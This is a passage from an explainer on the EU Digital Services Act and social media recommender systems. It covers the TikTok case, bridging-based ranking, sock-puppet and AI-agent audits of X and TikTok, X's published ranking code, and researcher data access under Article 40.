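The law firm Slaughter and May asked whether the Commission may legitimately force a platform to redesign itself when the first effect could be to destroy its value to creators and advertisers. The objection is serious because the Act mentions addiction only in its recitals, which help to interpret the law but create no duties. The rabbit-hole case avoids part of this problem, because Article 34 itself names serious harm to mental well-being. TikTok could still argue that requiring it to give up viewing time is disproportionate if a stronger "not interested" button would work nearly as well.

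TikTok's feed stays as it is while the case continues. The Act allows the Commission to order interim measures where users risk serious damage, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the Commission can intervene before the case ends. The Commission may have held back because an order to change the ranking before TikTok has answered would be easier to challenge in court.

### What else could a feed maximise?

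A company that had to stop maximising viewing time would need something else to maximise. In *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), for example, Aviv Ovadya, who works on technology governance, proposed rewarding posts that win approval from groups who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of one political camp and 10% of another, equally large camp approve of post A, while 45% of each approve of post B. Post A has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%, but a ranking based on each post's lower figure would put B ahead, by 45% to 10%.

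X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, where volunteers write and rate corrections to posts. Its basic model predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the user's and the note's positions on an axis of disagreement that the model learns from past ratings. The product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ accounts for approval that comes from being on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of side, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ is high enough.

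Bridging is harder to apply to a whole feed. Most posts get few ratings, and many have nothing to do with any dispute. Somebody must also decide which division to bridge. A post about a minority's grievance may deserve attention because the majority dislikes it, and bridging would push it down. Estimating people's political positions also means processing sensitive data, which EU law restricts. Bridging would do little about TikTok's rabbit holes, because people of every political persuasion can find a sad video absorbing. It is therefore much better suited to the risks to civic discourse covered by the Act than to the risks to mental health.

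The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends designing feeds for long-term user value, a goal that fits TikTok's case more closely. Such a feed would show people what they want on reflection rather than what holds their attention in the moment. A company could ask users whether they were glad to have seen a video, train a model to predict their answers, and give those predictions a large weight in the ranking.

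Few people answer surveys, though, and those who do may differ from the rest. Their answers also arrive more slowly than viewing data, which comes in every second. Companies may be tempted to measure continued visits over several months instead, but compulsive users also keep coming back. Asking people what they want doesn't always protect them either, since someone with an eating disorder may sincerely request more videos about dieting.

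To check whether a change helps in the long run, *Better Feeds* recommends keeping a random group of users on the old system for an extended period and comparing them with users on the new one. TikTok did this when it withheld its changes from about a tenth of its users. The method is sound, but if the new feature protects people, the comparison group goes without that protection. A company could leave minors out and stop the trial once the benefit was clear, but it would then learn less about the long-term effects on the users who most need protection.

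## What can outside researchers find out with test accounts, code and platform data?

TikTok could compare users with and without its safeguards because it controls which version of the feed each user gets. Outside researchers don't have that control, but they can set up accounts and record what appears in their feeds, read any code a company publishes, or request internal data under Article 40.

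### How to build an audit from test accounts

Harm to mental well-being, one of the risks in Article 34, is too vague to test directly. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose breaking such a risk into scenarios. Each scenario specifies the people affected, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the possible effect on society. In their example, TikTok's For You feed shows far too many videos about self-harm to someone in their early twenties going through a personal crisis, which might worsen a wider mental health crisis among young adults.

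A sock-puppet audit, which uses accounts that imitate users, can test the feed part of this scenario. Researchers could register accounts with ages between 18 and 25, scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression. They first have to decide what counts as a self-harm video and how many are "excessive", or they could read almost any result as confirmation.

To learn what the feed responds to, researchers need matched accounts that differ in one respect. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how to design such a comparison. One account might linger on sad videos while the other does not. Everything else that could affect the feed, such as location, language and time of day, has to be the same for both. Software then runs both accounts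 through a fixed routine and records every video they are shown, and people or a model label the results.

Even two identical accounts rarely get identical feeds, so the comparison also needs a baseline showing how much such feeds differ. If two identical accounts have 70 of every 100 videos in common, and two accounts that differ only in their stated age have 68 in common, age probably made little difference. Someone who looked only at the second pair might think age had changed about a third of the feed.

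Panigutti and colleagues point out that this kind of audit can also test compliance with Articles 27 and 38. For Article 38, researchers could train two accounts on different interests, switch both to the non-profiling option and see whether their feeds still differ by more than the baseline.

### AI-driven accounts on X

Most test accounts follow a script, so they behave rather unlike people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead let GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, choose what each account did. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and survey research on political types, and created 80 accounts for each. The 1,120 accounts used X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

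The model could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The team recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts. The For You shares in the table are calculated from the Following shares and the relative changes that the team reports.

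| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For You feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but this amounts to about 1.5 more in every hundred posts. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between personas. The share of toxic posts was 80.3% higher in the For You feed for left-leaning accounts, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. The share of right-leaning posts rose by more than a fifth for both groups, while left-leaning posts became 17% less common for right-leaning accounts.

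This is good evidence that new accounts got a different mix of posts in the For You feed, but weaker evidence that the ranking itself favours the right. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and the most popular of these may have leaned right in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because the AI agents chose whom to follow from X's suggestions.

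The team also tested whether a user's age, gender or location affects the feed on X. Within each persona, it kept the original profile for 20 accounts and changed one of these signals in each of three other groups of 20. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so differences in behaviour could not explain differences in the feed. On average across personas, the changes had little effect. Two of 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests.

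When the researchers estimated the effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice what chance would produce. Joint tests also showed differences for all six kinds of content they measured. X may therefore respond to age or gender in ways that vary between types of user and cancel out in the average. The researchers treat this part as exploratory, which seems right with only 20 accounts in each group.

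### Advertisements that the ban does not cover

Some of the researchers who criticised the yearly audits also ran their own audit. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok applies Article 28's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The Act defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote, so an influencer's video falls outside the definition if a cosmetics brand pays the influencer directly.

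In December 2025 the team ran pairs of accounts from Germany, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair shared a gender and an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. They spent a day searching for videos on their topic and liking them, then used the For You feed for an hour a day for ten days. There they watched, liked and saved every video on their topic and skipped the rest. The team dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its model labelled political videos poorly.

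The six remaining accounts received 7,095 videos. A model classified 1,346 of them as formal ads (which TikTok is paid to show), disclosed ads (which carry a label the creator switched on) or undisclosed ads (which have no such label). Its classifications matched human checks about nine times in ten.

The researchers then calculated a "profiling effect", which is the share of an account's ads that matched its interest minus that topic's share of the ads shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 of 148 disclosed and undisclosed ads (91.9%) were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (5.6%) for the other two minors. This gives a profiling effect of 86.3 percentage points.

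| Account | Formal ads: effect in points (number of ads) | Disclosed and undisclosed ads: effect in points (number of ads) |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | −23.8 (21) | +86.3 (148) |
| Beauty, adult | +16.4 (6) | +60.5 (240) |
| Fitness, minor | No ads shown | +83.7 (45) |
| Fitness, adult | +10.4 (301) | +67.2 (233) |
| Gaming, minor | +33.3 (7) | +93.2 (44) |
| Gaming, adult | +14.4 (208) | +87.3 (93) |

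The results for formal ads are consistent with the ban. The three minors together got 28 formal ads, against 515 for the adults, and the positive figure for the gaming minor is based on three ads out of seven. Creators had disclosed only 14 of the other 237 ads that minors received. Of the 223 undisclosed ads, 204 matched the account's interest.

The large effects for disclosed and undisclosed ads could arise without TikTok singling out minors for hidden advertising. An account that likes make-up videos will get more make-up videos, many of which promote products. A recommender that could not tell ads from other videos would produce much the same numbers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the ads matched the account's interest more often than the other videos did. The legal gap that Solarova and colleagues identify exists either way, since ordinary personalisation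 exposes minors to commercial content that the ban does not cover.

The study also used only one account per combination of age and interest. Its significance tests treat the ads as independent observations, although all the ads shown to one account depend on the same viewing history. Running 20 accounts per combination, as Morosini and colleagues did, would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance.

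### What test accounts cannot show

A test account that likes every beauty video and skips everything else does not behave like a real teenager. GPT-4o is more flexible, but Morosini and colleagues had to instruct it to do more than ignore a post at least once in every five, and all their accounts were new. They argue that the accounts only need to behave the same way in each group, and realistically enough to trigger personalisation, because a constant bias cancels out in the comparison. That is a good argument when testing whether X responds to a user's age, but it doesn't help much with measuring how toxic a typical user's feed is, because the model's choices influence what the feed shows next.

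Test accounts also can't show how common an exposure is, because researchers choose which accounts to create. Real users can fill part of this gap by donating their data. In the DataSkop project, which Meßmer and Degeling describe, volunteers shared the YouTube recommendations they got around the 2021 German election. The organisers recruited through public channels, so they reached some groups much more easily than others. Donors also usually can't supply everything that shaped their feed, such as years of viewing history.

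Researchers can't tell from a list of videos whether watching them made anyone ill. They can survey people about how they feel, but a survey alone cannot establish that the feed was the cause. For the self-harm scenario, Meßmer and Degeling suggest combining a survey with data on how many such videos are on the platform.

Researchers who use test accounts usually break the platform's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) allows this for research on systemic risks. That provision gives researchers access to public data but does not mention test accounts, so a platform could contest their reading.

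Finally, researchers can't tell from test accounts why a feed ranks posts as it does. A provocative post might rank highly because X's model predicts many replies, because X gives replies a large weight, or because an earlier stage found few other posts to rank. The test account receives the same post in all three cases. Even Twitter's own experiment, which found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, did not show why.

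### What X's published code shows

Source code might supply the explanation. X voluntarily published much of its recommender code in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished For You timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, ignoring old code that the current system doesn't run. They then sorted the components into four levels by how inspectable they are.

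| Level | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The weights on predicted actions |
| Interface only | That the code calls another system, but not how that system works | Labels from X's language model, Grok |
| Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

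For example, X might score a reply from an account with a blue tick for a user who does not follow that account. The code retrieves posts from about 35 sources outside the user's network and removes those that are too old. It then calculates the usual weighted sum, using a model called Navi to predict 15 kinds of engagement. Because the post is a reply and comes from outside the user's network, the code multiplies its score by two default factors of 0.75, which reduces it to 0.5625 of the original.

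The release omits the most important parts of this calculation. It does not include Navi, and all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0. If X used those defaults, every post's weighted sum would be zero, so the real values must come from somewhere else. For 22 of the weights, the code allows any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader can't tell whether X rewards or penalises the corresponding actions.

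Bekavac and Mayer identified 13 missing components, including Navi and the production weights. Others are Grok's instructions and label definitions, and the switches that determine which parts of the system run. X could probably disclose more. In 2023 a researcher named Messing found weights in a companion repository. They made a reply count 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much if the post's author engaged with the reply.

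The code does provide evidence about particular mechanisms. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue tick by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 these boosts had disappeared or were in code that no longer ran. The tick is still an input to Navi, but nobody outside X can tell how much it matters. The code also has a Grok label for a post's political leaning, with a comment that the label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this.

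The researchers can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, and they did not analyse the rewritten version it released in January 2026. Publishing more code would not entirely solve the problem, because Navi learns from data and Grok may label the same post differently on a second run. Morosini and colleagues add that the patterns auditors look for often emerge from what a system optimises, and that auditors can't find them just by reading its source code.

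### Asking for data under Article 40

For years, researchers relied on tools that companies offered voluntarily. X withdrew free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40(12) legally requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data.

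The Commission enforced this duty against X on 5 December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers effective access to public data (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). One of its objections was that X's terms banned researchers from collecting such data automatically.

In October 2025 the Commission had also sent preliminary findings to TikTok and Meta. It considered their procedures for requesting public data so burdensome that researchers often got incomplete or unreliable data. TikTok's commitments of December 2025 concerned its advertising archive, and Pingen lists the investigation into its data access as still open in early 2026. When the Commission reviewed its enforcement on public data in May 2026, it named only AliExpress as having made commitments.

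Public data doesn't show who saw a post or why. For that, researchers need the vetted route, which opened in late October 2025. It has four main steps:

1. The researchers specify what data they need, why they need it and how they will protect it. Platforms publish catalogues of their data, but under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex these need not be complete and do not limit what researchers may request.
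2. They apply to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform is based. The home coordinator only gives an opinion. For most of the largest platforms the decision falls to the Irish regulator, which accepts documents only in English or Irish, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
3. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. If the platform objects, for instance to protect trade secrets, it must propose another way to provide access, and the regulator decides.
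4. The researchers get the data on the regulator's terms. The regulator can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions.

A regulator can refuse an application for data before the platform can object. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid political content spread around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven requirements.

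Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, although they worked full-time at two universities. They had also submitted documents in the wrong language. The regulator wanted more information about their independence from commercial interests, data security, the need for the data and what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible, but easier to follow at large universities that have such staff.

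National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The vetted route had therefore produced no findings about any recommender almost seven months after it opened.

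### The data that would settle the matter

To learn what a feed maximises, researchers would first need the weights used in production, when they applied and to which users. These would show what the company rewards, but not how much each weight changes what people see. Facebook once counted emoji reactions, including the angry face, as worth five times as much as a like. Critics blamed this for spreading misinformation and violent content, and after Facebook reversed the change, users got less problematic content, according to Meßmer and Degeling.

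No outside audit can show both whether a recommender's objective changes what people see and whether what they see harms them. Researchers could study this if TikTok halved the weight on viewing time for a random 1% of its users. They could use exposure logs, which record what each person saw and in what order, to count how many people in that group and in a comparison group got twenty sad videos in a row. They would also need enough people in both groups to agree to answer questions about their health.

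Platforms have some good reasons to be cautious. Exposure logs are very personal, so researchers would have to analyse them in a secure system. Spammers could exploit current weights, although a company could reduce that risk by releasing them after a delay. It might still object that the weights are trade secrets.

The implementing rules list individual exposure histories and the results of such experiments as examples of data researchers can request. Bekavac and Mayer note that Article 40(4) neither names nor excludes source code. The Commission's summary of the 49 applications mentions illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, but it doesn't make clear whether anyone has yet asked for a platform's ranking weights.
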